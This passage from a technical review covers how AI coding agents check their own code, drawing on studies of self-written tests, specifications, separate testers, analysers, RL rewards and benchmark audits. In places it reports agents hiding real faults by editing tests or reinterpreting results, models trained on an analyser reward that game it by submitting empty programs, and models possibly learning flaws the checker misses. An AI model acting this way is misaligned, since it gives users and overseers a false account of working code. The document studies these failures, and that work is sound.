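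GPT-5.6 Sol could write a correct program for this task. It succeeded in two of five trials with SimpleAgent and in all five with OpenHands, though OpenHands also gave it access to the internet.

### Expected values that match the mistake

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's own expected outputs affect its test results by replacing them with correct ones. It used 200 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, and models that are now old, such as DeepSeek-V3. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed at a rate up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When the model generated random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the pass rate was at most 5% higher than on the official tests.

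The comparison suggests that most of the false confidence came from the expected outputs rather than from a poor choice of inputs. Part of the difference may arise because a model that has to work out the answers itself will tend to choose small, easy inputs. The two figures are also maximums, which may come from different models or problems. Even so, the model's mistakes in tests and in code can't have been independent, because an unrelated wrong answer in a test would make the code fail and lower the pass rate.

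The same models had trouble recognising bad tests by reading them. When they judged their own test cases, they erred mostly by accepting wrong ones.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure that causes false alarms instead of false passes. The researchers asked models to write verifiers, programs that should accept every valid solution to a task and reject every invalid one. While writing a verifier, a model could try it on its own solutions. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions across 222 tasks.

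One task concerned a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's sample repair changed a file called `query.py`, and the verifier accepted it. But the verifier also had a rule limiting which files a repair could change, and this rule excluded some files that the task allowed. None of the agent's tests changed an `__init__.py` file, so the agent never saw the rule reject a valid repair.

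Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing, meaning that the tests confirm that a chosen solution passes but don't check the other conditions. A valid repair that differs from the agent's own in some way the task allows would expose the bad rule. More repairs to permitted files wouldn't expose it, and neither would invalid repairs, because the verifier could reject them for the wrong reason and still appear to work. Tests of the sales report would also be confirmatory if every imagined day contained only sales.

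The researchers found confirmatory tests in 8 of the 16 faulty verifiers they examined closely. In the other 8, the agent submitted the verifier without ever getting a valid solution to pass. The researchers chose the 16 to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

### When a self-written test fails

Leith looked for mistakes that an agent had caught while it worked, whereas the studies described so far examined wrong code or wrong verifiers that agents had already submitted. The agent, Claude, had written an entire 21,000-line tool, including 1,467 tests, for recovering data formats from Apple software. Leith searched the session records for failed test runs that were followed by an edit and a passing run. He used an AI to separate real mistakes from those the agent had introduced deliberately to see whether a test would catch them, and a person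 checked each case that the AI classed as a defect.

Claude wrote code on 105 occasions, and 15 of them produced a mistake of this kind, which made the test suite fail. The new test was wrong in eight cases, the code was wrong in four, and in the other three Claude had changed the code correctly but hadn't updated an older test.

This makes it hard to give agents a simple rule about failing tests. Changing the test was the correct response in 11 of the 15 cases, but in 30 of the 249 wrong finite-element submissions, the agent hid a real fault by changing the test or reinterpreting its result. A failing test shows that the code and the expected value disagree, and the agent needs other information to decide which of them is wrong. Models can also learn during training to tamper with tests, which is covered in the discussion of rewards below.

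Claude corrected all 15 mistakes before committing the code (saving it to the project's history), but the study guaranteed this result by counting a mistake only if a test caught it and a later edit fixed it. This left out any mistakes that no test caught, and the commit history suggests that some existed. Between 16 and 21 of the project's 210 commits were reactions to a problem, depending on which of two models classified them. The possible triggers included failing tests, but also two decoders that disagreed about the same input or an outside program that rejected the tool's output. The study covers one project, so its 14% rate of caught mistakes may not apply elsewhere.

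### Writing the tests first

If faulty code influences the tests that come after it, writing the tests first should help. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared writing tests before the code with writing them after. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each exercise in three sets of Python problems. They kept only solutions that ran, gave wrong answers, and failed no more than half of the official tests. For each exercise they selected the solution that failed the fewest tests, since its fault would be the hardest to find.

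Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't appear to remove the effect of seeing the code. The effect fits how language models work, because they generate each piece of text from all the text before it, including the faulty code.

Changing the order takes almost no extra effort, so the gain is worthwhile, but the tests still missed three quarters of these deliberately difficult faults. A model that hasn't seen the code can still misread the request in the same way when it writes the tests. The experiment also can't show how many false alarms the early tests would raise, because its sample contained only faulty programs.

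### Writing the tests from a fuller specification

Giving the test writer more information has a larger effect. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote short requests, or tickets, for small Python functions, and a separate list of rules for each. For example, the ticket for a function that limits a number to a range might not mention what to do if the lower limit is above the upper one, but the rules would cover it. The coding model saw only the ticket. It produced 48 drafts across eight tasks, and 30 were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote all the tests, under different instructions.

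| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 |
| The ticket, with an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The ticket, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The ticket and the rules, in one paragraph | 27 |
| The ticket, with many random inputs and general properties to check | 28 |
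| The ticket and the rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

The rules mattered far more than the number of tests or how the model planned them. They also reduced false alarms. On three other tasks, tests written from the ticket and the edge-case instruction wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. When the researchers used functions from Python's standard library as the reference for correct behavior, the false-alarm rate without the rules was 68%.

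A good detection rate isn't enough if the tests also reject correct code. The random tests caught 28 of the 30 faulty drafts, but 2 of 15 sets also rejected the correct reference program because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", although the specification had no such rule. An agent that acts on a false alarm can make its code worse. In another task, a function had to write durations such as "1h", leaving out units with a value of zero. When the test writer wasn't given that rule, its tests required "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the code to match. None of the final versions in that group was correct, whereas all were correct when the test writer had the rules.

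The tests succeeded by using rules that the coding model never saw, so the experiment partly compares a well-informed tester with a badly informed coder. A team that had the rules would give them to the coder as well, and the 30 out of 30 result doesn't show how many faults the tests would catch then. The researchers also wrote the eight tasks themselves, around cases that a short ticket leaves out. But they found a similar advantage with rules from published standards and with existing library code.

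The method depends on someone having written down the rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the number of faulty drafts the tests caught fell from 30 to 6. When they added a false rule that described the fault as correct behaviour, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rule was also in the list, but 15 of the 87 tests now expected wrong behaviour.

### Agreement among several solutions

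When there is no fuller specification, a model can generate several solutions and several tests and look for agreement among them. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, built a method of this kind, called ConVerTest. The model completes each test several times, and the method keeps the most frequent version. It then runs every solution on every test and puts solutions that pass exactly the same tests into one group. Each group receives a score:

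- score = (number of tests passed) × √(number of solutions in the group)

ConVerTest treats a solution from the highest-scoring group as correct and discards any test that this solution fails. Without this method, only 35–51% of the tests that one small model wrote for a set of realistic Python tasks were valid. ConVerTest raised the share of valid tests by up to 39% over simpler methods, and the share of planted faults that the tests caught by up to 18%.

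The scoring rule can also remove the only tests that would reveal a shared mistake. Suppose a model writes ten versions of the sales report, eight that add refunds and two that subtract them. It also writes ten tests, of which six involve no refunds and four correctly expect subtraction. The eight wrong versions pass six tests and score 6 × √8, about 17.0. The two correct versions pass all ten tests and score 10 × √2, about 14.1. The method therefore selects the wrong group and discards the four tests that check refunds.

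How often this happens depends on how much a model's mistakes overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared faulty contest solutions by the tests they passed and failed. Most pairs of model-written solutions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same passes and failures. Solutions from a single model were even more alike, and human solutions varied more. Knight and Leveson's students also made overlapping mistakes, so agreement between people's programs is imperfect evidence that they are correct. These results suggest that agreement between several runs of one model is weaker evidence.

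Zhang and colleagues found that test cases pooled from several models identified wrong solutions better than one model's cases did. Pooling has limits if all the testers lack the same information. Haeri and Ghelichi found that eight combined sets of edge-case tests, which a model had written without the rules, detected far fewer faults than a single set written from the rules.

### A separate tester

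Agents can also divide the work, with one model writing the code and another trying to break it. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both models read the task description but kept separate conversation histories. The tester could run the program but couldn't read its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent written comments to the coder. Only the tester could approve a submission.

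In one run, Fable wrote a program for rubber-like materials that matched a known exact solution to about eleven decimal places. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary of the object by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved with it, but one didn't. As in the check on the skewed brick, the expected result came from physics, not from the program. Fable traced the error to a wrong derivative and corrected it, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the independent evaluation.

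The success rate was 92.9% with Astra as coder and Fable as tester, and 88.2% with the roles reversed. In a single response without testing, Astra had succeeded in 82.4% of trials and Fable in 87.1%. The researchers never ran either model alone in SimpleAgent, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the separate tester. Astra's gain of about 10 percentage points is close to the average the other six models gained just by running and revising their own code, though improvements are harder to make when the starting success rate is as high as Astra's.

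The tester approved 16 wrong submissions out of 170. Fifteen of these came from two tasks that required the Specht element, a triangular piece for modelling thin plates. Across 15 models, only 4 of 75 single-response attempts to write the element's basic formulas succeeded, so the tester probably didn't know enough to catch the errors. A second model that reads the same description can notice a case the coder forgot, but it can't check a formula that neither model knows.

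### Training a model to verify

The remedies so far leave the model itself unchanged. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ReVeal*, trained one model to alternate between writing code and testing it. They used about 11,000 programming contest problems that came with official tests and correct solutions. After each step, the model received a reward:

- reward for tests = (tests that the correct solution passes) ÷ (tests written)
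- reward for revised code = 5 × (share of official tests passed now − share passed before)

A model could earn the full reward for tests by writing trivial ones that any program passes. To discourage this, the researchers also rewarded each round of testing for how much the code improved afterward. They kept the reward for tests separate from the code step, so the model couldn't gain by writing trivial code that was easy to test.

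On newer contest problems, the trained model solved 36.9% at its first attempt and 42.4% after up to 19 rounds. Revision corrected 10.56% of the solutions that were wrong at first and broke only 0.18% of those that were right, so the model did little damage by acting on its own false alarms. An otherwise similar model trained to answer once solved 36.5%.

The reward for tests contributed little of this benefit. On a different base model, training with the final result as the only reward gave 37.5%, and adding the step-by-step rewards gave 38.0%. Most of the benefit seems to come from training the model to run its code and revise it over several rounds.

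The training also relied on known correct solutions, which the model doesn't have in use. The system ran a test written by the model only if the correct solution passed it. After training, the model had to use all its tests without this check. It may have learned better habits, such as trying boundary values. Contest problems state their requirements exactly, so the experiment didn't test whether such training helps when a model misreads what the user wants.

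### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

Stronger models submit faulty code less often, so self-testing has fewer faults to catch. In 170 finite-element runs per model, Claude Opus 5 produced 19 wrong submissions, DeepSeek V4 Flash 59 and GPT-5.6 Luna 68. But Opus 5's wrong submissions were no less likely to share an assumption or error with the model's own tests. Judges found this in 7 of its 19 cases and 11 of Luna's 68. Nineteen cases are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in them suggests that stronger models have solved the problem of shared errors.

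Haeri and Ghelichi's results are more discouraging. They gave the same test writer the ticket and an instruction to cover edge cases, and varied the coding model from small to large. The tests caught 11 of 15 faulty drafts from the smallest model, 7 of 15 from the middle one and 2 of 11 from the largest. Undetected faulty drafts therefore rose from 4 to 8 to 9, out of 24 drafts per model. With so few tasks the exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense, because a better coder avoids the obvious mistakes and makes mostly those that the tester is also unlikely to think of. After repairs, 62% of the functions were correct for all three coding models.

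A model that writes code well may still write poor tests. In a separate experiment, Hamdi and colleagues counted a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of correct code in single responses, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct code in 54.1% of trials, and 74.3% of its tests succeeded.

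Yet in 59 of the 68 times Luna submitted wrong code as an agent, its tests had covered too few kinds of case. Luna probably wrote better tests in the test-writing experiment because it was told which behaviour each test should check, whereas as an agent it had to decide for itself what might be wrong.

More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. Among the 19 models that Yin and colleagues compared under the same conditions, GPT-6 Astra wrote the best verifiers, which rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its combined score by half a point in one agent framework and lowered it by 1.3 points in another. In the first framework, the extra effort mostly went into running more code. The number of runs that used all 20 of their allowed executions rose from 4 to 77, out of 127.

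## Experiments with independent tests, analysers and reviewers

In those experiments, many faults got through because the model lacked relevant information or omitted a test. An independent check can supply what was missing. A compiler contains the rules of a language, an analyser contains a list of dangerous patterns, a hidden test records somebody else's expectations, and a maintainer remembers the project's history. These checks range from ones that take a few seconds of computing to ones that take a skilled person's time.

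### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run. It rejects code that breaks the language's rules, which exposes most build errors.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined code that seven models wrote for 1,651 contest-style problems in four compiled languages. They collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed during testing. The last two columns of the table give the most common causes of compilation failure, as shares of the errors that occurred with a plain prompt.

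| Language | Failed to compile | Crashed in testing | Missing import | Mismatched types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 | 56.6% | 20.3% |
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 | 8.1% | 43.0% |
| C | 12,304 | 9,135 | 35.5% | 21.9% |
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 | 20.5% | 43.4% |

Each model wrote five solutions per problem and language under each of two prompts, for a total of about 115,000 programs per language. Roughly 20% of the Rust programs failed to compile, compared with 6% of the Java programs. Part of the difference comes from Rust's stricter compiler, and the models had probably also seen less Rust in training. Violations of Rust's rules about which part of a program may use or change a value made up 16.7% of the Rust compilation errors. These rules also reject some programs that would run safely, which is one of the compromises that Rice's theorem forces on any checker.

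The language also affects which faults are visible when the program runs. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for its type, caused 44.0% of the crashes in Rust but about 4–5% of those in C, C++ and Java. The models probably made the same mistake in all four languages, but Rust's debug mode stops the program when a number overflows, while the other three usually carry on with a wrong number. Rust normally leaves this check out of the optimised build that customers receive, so an overflow that crashes the program in testing can go unnoticed in production.

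Getting code to compile often doesn't make it correct. When the models received the error message for a missing import and tried again, the error disappeared about 80% of the time, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed all their tests. Crashes were harder to repair. Depending on the type of crash, 63–75% of the revised programs still crashed or no longer compiled.

Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, so we can't tell from their data what share of all faults a compiler would catch. They used a model to sort the errors by cause, and its labels exactly matched human labels in 81–91% of a checked sample. The coding models are fairly old by now, and their results differed a lot. In C++, Qwen2.5 14B omitted 1,331 imports, while the newer gpt-oss 120B omitted one.

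Python doesn't check types before a program runs, so many teams add a type checker such as MyPy. Suppose the card function multiplies `order.net` by `1.20` instead of `Decimal("1.20")`. Python doesn't allow a `Decimal` to be multiplied by a floating-point number, and if the code declares that `order.net` is a `Decimal`, MyPy can detect the error before anyone charges a card. Without that declaration, MyPy misses the error because it has no type to check.

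Linters detect slightly more kinds of problems than parsers do. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares several automatic signals for training coding models. The simplest only checks that a parser can read the program. Another uses the linter Pylint, which also reports undefined names, unreachable code and unused variables.

These tools work without any information about what the program is for, so they take little effort to use but can't detect errors such as refunds in the wrong column of a sales report.

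### How an analyser finds an injection flaw

Security analysers go further by following data through the program. Suppose the shop has a page where customers look up an order:

```python
def order_details(user, order_id):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function pastes whatever the customer typed into a database command, which allows SQL injection. If an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the command selects any order whose number is x or for which 1 equals 1, so the database returns every order.

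A data-flow rule finds it in four steps:

- It marks `order_id` as a source, because the value comes from outside.
- It marks `db.execute` as a sink, a place where untrusted data can do harm.
- It follows the value from `order_id` into `query`, and from `query` into `db.execute`.
- It looks for anything on that path that makes the value safe, finds nothing, and reports a flaw.

The usual repair sends the command and the value separately:

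```python
def order_details(user, order_id):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))
```

The database now treats the input only as an order number, and the analyser reports no further problems. But any customer can still read another customer's order by typing its number, because the function never compares `user` with the order's owner. The data-flow rule misses this because no dangerous value reaches a dangerous place. The flaw is a missing check, and the code doesn't show that one is needed, since the same two lines would be fine on a page of public product descriptions.

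Someone can write a rule to detect missing permission checks, but they must first list which actions need permission and what counts as a check. A general-purpose analyser doesn't include this list for each project. Similarly, the injection rule can't detect the double charge because it doesn't check the order of events.

### Program analysis as a training reward

An analyser is cheap enough to run on every program a model writes during training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, used one in this way. Their method, REAL, combines two rewards:

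- quality reward = 1 if the analyser finds no flaw, otherwise 0
- function reward = share of the unit tests that the program passes
- total reward = α × quality reward + (1 − α) × function reward

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A program that doesn't run scores −1. The security analyser covers 18 types of weakness, mostly by following data from sources to sinks, as described above. It is designed to miss few flaws, even if that means more false alarms. The researchers used MyPy to assess maintainability.

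The table shows what happened to a model with 7 billion parameters on 85 held-out database tasks.

| Reward in training | Passes all tests | Analyser finds no flaw | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The most important result, in the second row, is that training on tests alone made the model better at the tasks but left nearly all of its programs with an apparent injection flaw. Pasting input into a command is a simple way to get the right answer, and doing so never lowered the model's test score. A model can therefore become less safe even as every metric its trainers track improves.

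The analyser alone is also a poor reward. In early experiments, the model learned to submit empty programs or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. Adding the tests prevented this reward hacking.

The 100% result is limited evidence of security because the same analyser set the reward and graded the programs. It means that the analyser found no flaws, but a model trained against it may have learned to write flaws it can't detect. On a broader set of 164 security tasks, REAL raised the share of programs that passed both checks from 11.0% to 61.6%. The weaknesses covered by these tasks include missing authorisation, so Yao and colleagues did write a rule for the kind of flaw that data-flow analysis misses. However, their programs were short and self-contained, and in a real project the necessary permission rule may be in another file or not written down at all.

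These experiments also give an idea of how often a type checker raises false alarms. Before the extra training, the model's programs passed all the tests on 59.0% of a set of general programming tasks, but passed both the tests and the MyPy type checker on only 10.8%. MyPy therefore flagged about four in five of the working programs. Many such warnings concern missing type declarations, which matter if someone has to maintain the code, so they are false alarms only if the sole concern is whether it works.

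### Code that hides its own failures

Some faults are hard to notice because the code reports success when something has gone wrong. The shop's agent might write this:

```python
def record_sale(amount):
    try:
        sales_report.add(amount)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("report failed")
    return "ok"
```

A test with a working sales report will pass, but if the report's storage is full, the function still returns "ok" and the sale is missing from the total. Error-handling code deserves attention whether a person or an AI writes it, because trivial mistakes in it also caused many of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied in human-written systems.

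*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes an inspection scheme for such code with 15 checks, 13 performed by a program and two by a person. The checks look for problems such as functions that return success after a critical step has failed, handlers that suppress every kind of error, retries that might repeat a payment, and tests that cover only the case where nothing goes wrong. Parris suspects that training causes the pattern, because human raters penalise a crash more than a wrong result that raises no error.

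He compared 955 files from agents' pull requests with 955 files attributed to people, matched by language and size. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the agents' code and 0.242 in the human code. The agents' rate was higher in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The largest gap was in exception handling, where the agents' code failed 263 checks and the human code failed 185. The human code failed more checks on unsupervised background tasks, 96 against 80.

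A single file can distort such counts. In an earlier comparison of 300 human-written and 300 agent-written files, the human TypeScript looked twice as bad as the agents', but one file produced 22 of the 32 serious findings in the human code. The later study included at most four files from any project.

AIRA's validation hasn't gone much further than this. The studies count how often a pattern occurs, not how often it is a fault. The function above is correct, for example, if the shop has decided that a broken report should never stop a sale. Parris acknowledges that some flagged patterns are not defects, but measuring the false-alarm rate would require someone to review the findings with the code's owners. Yuan and colleagues' Aspirator, which looks for similar patterns, has better support, since developers confirmed or fixed most of the findings they received. The theory about training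 is also untested. Parris proposes testing it by comparing a model before and after training on human ratings.

### Tests from an outside source

Hidden tests can find departures from the specification, which the tools above mostly can't. How many they find depends on the inputs.

In LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark of programming contest problems, a model generates the test inputs and a known correct solution computes the expected outputs, so the outputs are reliable. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard problems. Some of these may have been slow rather than wrong, because LeetCode also rejects programs that take too long.

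This can be consistent with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that random inputs with correct outputs raised pass rates by at most 5% over the official tests, because the two figures have different denominators. Suppose a model passes 12% of hard problems on weak tests and 7% on strict ones. The pass rates differ by only five points, but more than 40% of the passes on the weak tests are false.

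Generating more tests of the same kind doesn't fix the problem. If every test had an independent 10% chance of exposing a wrong program, 100 tests would expose nearly all wrong programs. But tests from one generator resemble each other, and what one misses the next will probably miss. Ma and colleagues approximate the effect with a standard formula for correlated samples, where *p* is the average chance that a test exposes the fault and *ρ* is the correlation between tests:

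- effective number of tests = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)
- detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*) raised to the effective number of tests

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.1, 100 tests are equivalent to about nine independent ones and detect 62% of wrong programs. As *n* grows, the effective number of tests approaches 1/*ρ* = 10, which limits the detection rate to 65%. The formula is an approximation, but detection rates in the experiments also levelled off.

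Better test inputs help more. The researchers gathered 1,840 contest problems with an average of 37 wrong human submissions each. Their method, SAGA, gives a model both correct and incorrect human solutions and asks it to find inputs that would separate them. The resulting tests caught 90.6% of the wrong submissions, but they caught all of a problem's known wrong submissions for only 32.6% of the problems.

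The wrong human submissions were also more varied than the models' mistakes, which clustered together, so tests built from models' mistakes often missed human bugs. This matters less as more of the code under test comes from models, but a benchmark built this way will overstate the correctness of any model that begins to make different mistakes.

A tester without a correct solution can compare several programs written for the same request. If two programs give different answers where only one answer is right, at least one program is wrong. So if randomly chosen pairs from a model disagree on 40% of tasks, at least 20% of its programs must be wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin and Madadi, 2026) used this idea to identify about two thirds of incorrect programs, with no false positives on the average task. Using 50 programs per task instead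 of 10 raised this share by eight percentage points. Like any check by agreement, this method can't detect a mistake that all the programs share.

### Review by another model

A reviewing model reads the change and comments on it. It can in principle detect any of the seven kinds of defect, including a missing permission check, because names and context can suggest that the check should exist. It can also report problems that do not exist, and a developer has to read every comment.

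The clearest figure on faults caught is still Anthropic's estimate of roughly a third. It comes without a false-comment rate, so a team can't tell how much time it would waste reading false comments to catch that third.

Parris tested MiniMax-M2 as a reviewer on three files in which his scanner had reported 22 failed checks. He asked the model to apply the same checks, and it marked 17 of the 22 as passed and found no failures in two of the files. Parris regards this as a sign that when models review code, they miss the same quiet failures that they write. That is possible, but nobody had established that the scanner's 22 findings were real faults, and the test covered only one model and three files from one company.

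A reviewer from the same model family as the coder may miss the same faults. One model's wrong solutions resemble each other, which is a reason to mix families. But models from different companies can still lack the same knowledge, as Hamdi and colleagues' coder and tester apparently did with the Specht element. Settling the question would require giving reviewers from the same and different families the same faulty changes, mixed with some correct ones. Until then, it seems prudent to treat a model's approval of code from its own family as weak evidence.

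### What maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept agents' code that had already passed its tests. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a software project.

The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the project as it was at the time. An automated grader then checks the agent's change with tests the agent has not seen. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 of the problems. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

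The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, without being told which pull requests came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged them all years before. A reviewer's rejection is therefore a noisy signal. If the original decisions were right, the maintainers wrongly rejected nearly a third of the human repairs, though standards may have risen since.

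To allow for this noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's with this adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

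The maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection:

- The change didn't solve the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It solved the problem but broke other code.
- The quality was poor, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The hidden tests should ideally have caught the first two, so even real projects' tests pass some faulty code. The third is mostly about maintainability, which tests can't measure. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. More of Claude Opus 4's rejections were for quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

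METR cautions that the gap doesn't show the models couldn't have written acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change and try again. Better instructions might also have removed many of the complaints about style. The maintainers had no automated checks, because the old versions of the projects no longer supported them, and they might have recognised some of the human repairs. But they were also told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now about a year old. There was some sign that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that result disappears when only the leading models are counted.

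The study also assumes that somebody independent reads the code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. They also found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is the normal rate for human changes. Whether a check by the developer who wrote the prompt is proper oversight depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or an author. That developer can judge better than anyone whether the agent misread the request, but is likely to share any mistake already in the request.

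### When the tests reject correct code

The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 changes that the automated grader had rejected, covering 27 of the problems. They found valid changes for only one of these problems (3.7%). This suggests that the grader rarely rejects valid changes, although an audit from the month before seems to suggest the opposite.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of those 138. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) describes the two main types of flaw. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular function names that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked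 for features unrelated to the task.

A good solution can fail such a test. Suppose the shop asks for a function that subtracts refunds, and a hidden test calls it `net_daily_total`. An agent that writes a correct function but names it `daily_total_after_refunds` will fail. The test is independent of the agent's assumptions, as a check should be, but it depends on a name that nobody gave the agent.

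The two results differ mainly because of how the problems were selected. According to Moen (2026), the auditors chose problems that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Whale Alert names GPT-5.2 instead, but in both accounts a strong model often failed these problems. A test that rejects correct solutions makes any model fail often, so problems with flawed tests are overrepresented in this group. Suppose 75 of the 500 problems (15%) have flawed tests, and a strong model fails all of those and a tenth of the other 425. It would then fail 75 problems with flawed tests and about 42 with sound ones, so nearly two thirds of the problems it failed would have flawed tests.

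In the real audit, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems. Even if all the others were sound, that would be 16.4% of the benchmark.

METR's 27 problems came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random draw. Even in a random sample, one in 27 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. OpenAI's auditors asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers asked whether it had wrongly rejected one of the changes they reviewed. If a weak agent's code is wrong, a flawed test that rejects it has not raised a false alarm, so both results can be right. False alarms matter more as models improve, because flawed tests will cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

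OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, as a replacement. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, using a pipeline that searched the models' attempts and failures for signs of flawed tasks. The Decoder reports that about 30% of the tasks were broken, because tests and descriptions taken from real projects were often too strict, too vague or misleading for someone who hadn't been part of the developers' discussions.

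## Turning delayed outcomes into training rewards

Tests, analysers and reviewers check code before anyone depends on it. The shop cares about what happens later, such as whether customers pay the right amount and whether the next developer can change the tax rate safely. In principle, developers could use reinforcement learning to train a coding model on those later outcomes. In this method, the model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any change that later caused an incident could get a low reward.

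Such a reward would come months after the work, and for most changes never, because nobody traces every complaint back to the code that caused it. Developers therefore use reward distillation, which means training a predictor on early evidence, such as the record of the agent's work or the user's next message, and using its predictions as the reward. A predictor that estimates from the record of an agent's work whether the work succeeded is called a critic.

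The table shows when evidence about the shop's code might arrive. The times are invented.

| Time after the request | Event | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The agent runs its tests. | The missing import |
| 30 minutes | The user looks at the result and replies. | Refunds added to the sales total |
| 3 days | A reviewer reads the change and someone merges it. | The secret key in the source file |
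| 2 weeks | Customers use the release. | The provider's "pending" reply |
| 2 months | A holiday sale brings heavy traffic. | The double charge |
| 1 year | The tax rate changes. | The second copy of the tax rule |

The rewards that developers have tried mostly use evidence from the first three rows. Whether a model can learn anything about the last three from these rewards depends on how well the early evidence predicts the late outcome.

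### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for a late outcome a surrogate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the usual conditions. To apply them to code, let *A* be the version of the coding model, *S* the early measure, *X* what we knew about the project beforehand, and *Y* the late outcome:

- surrogate condition: *Y* is independent of *A*, given *S* and *X*
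- comparability: *Y* depends on *S* and *X* in the same way in the past data and in the new cases
- surrogate index: μ(*S*, *X*) = the average of *Y* among past cases with the same *S* and *X*

The surrogate condition, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, means that the model affects the late outcome only through the early measure. For example, if the early measure is whether the team merged a change, the late outcome among merged changes must not depend on which model wrote them. When both conditions hold and a company assigns tasks to models at random, it can compare two models by averaging the index over their recent changes, without waiting for the late outcome.

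*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) relied on the same condition to study price discounts. The discounts had to affect long-term retention only through things the company could measure early, such as how much content customers used and what they paid. The condition would fail if customers also learned to leave and wait for the next discount.

In an invented example of how it could fail for code, the late outcome is whether a change still works properly after a year. In the past data, 90% of merged changes still worked properly, so the index is 0.9 for a merged change and 0 for a rejected one.

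| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that the team merges | 60% | 70% |
| Share that the index predicts will work after a year | 54% | 63% |
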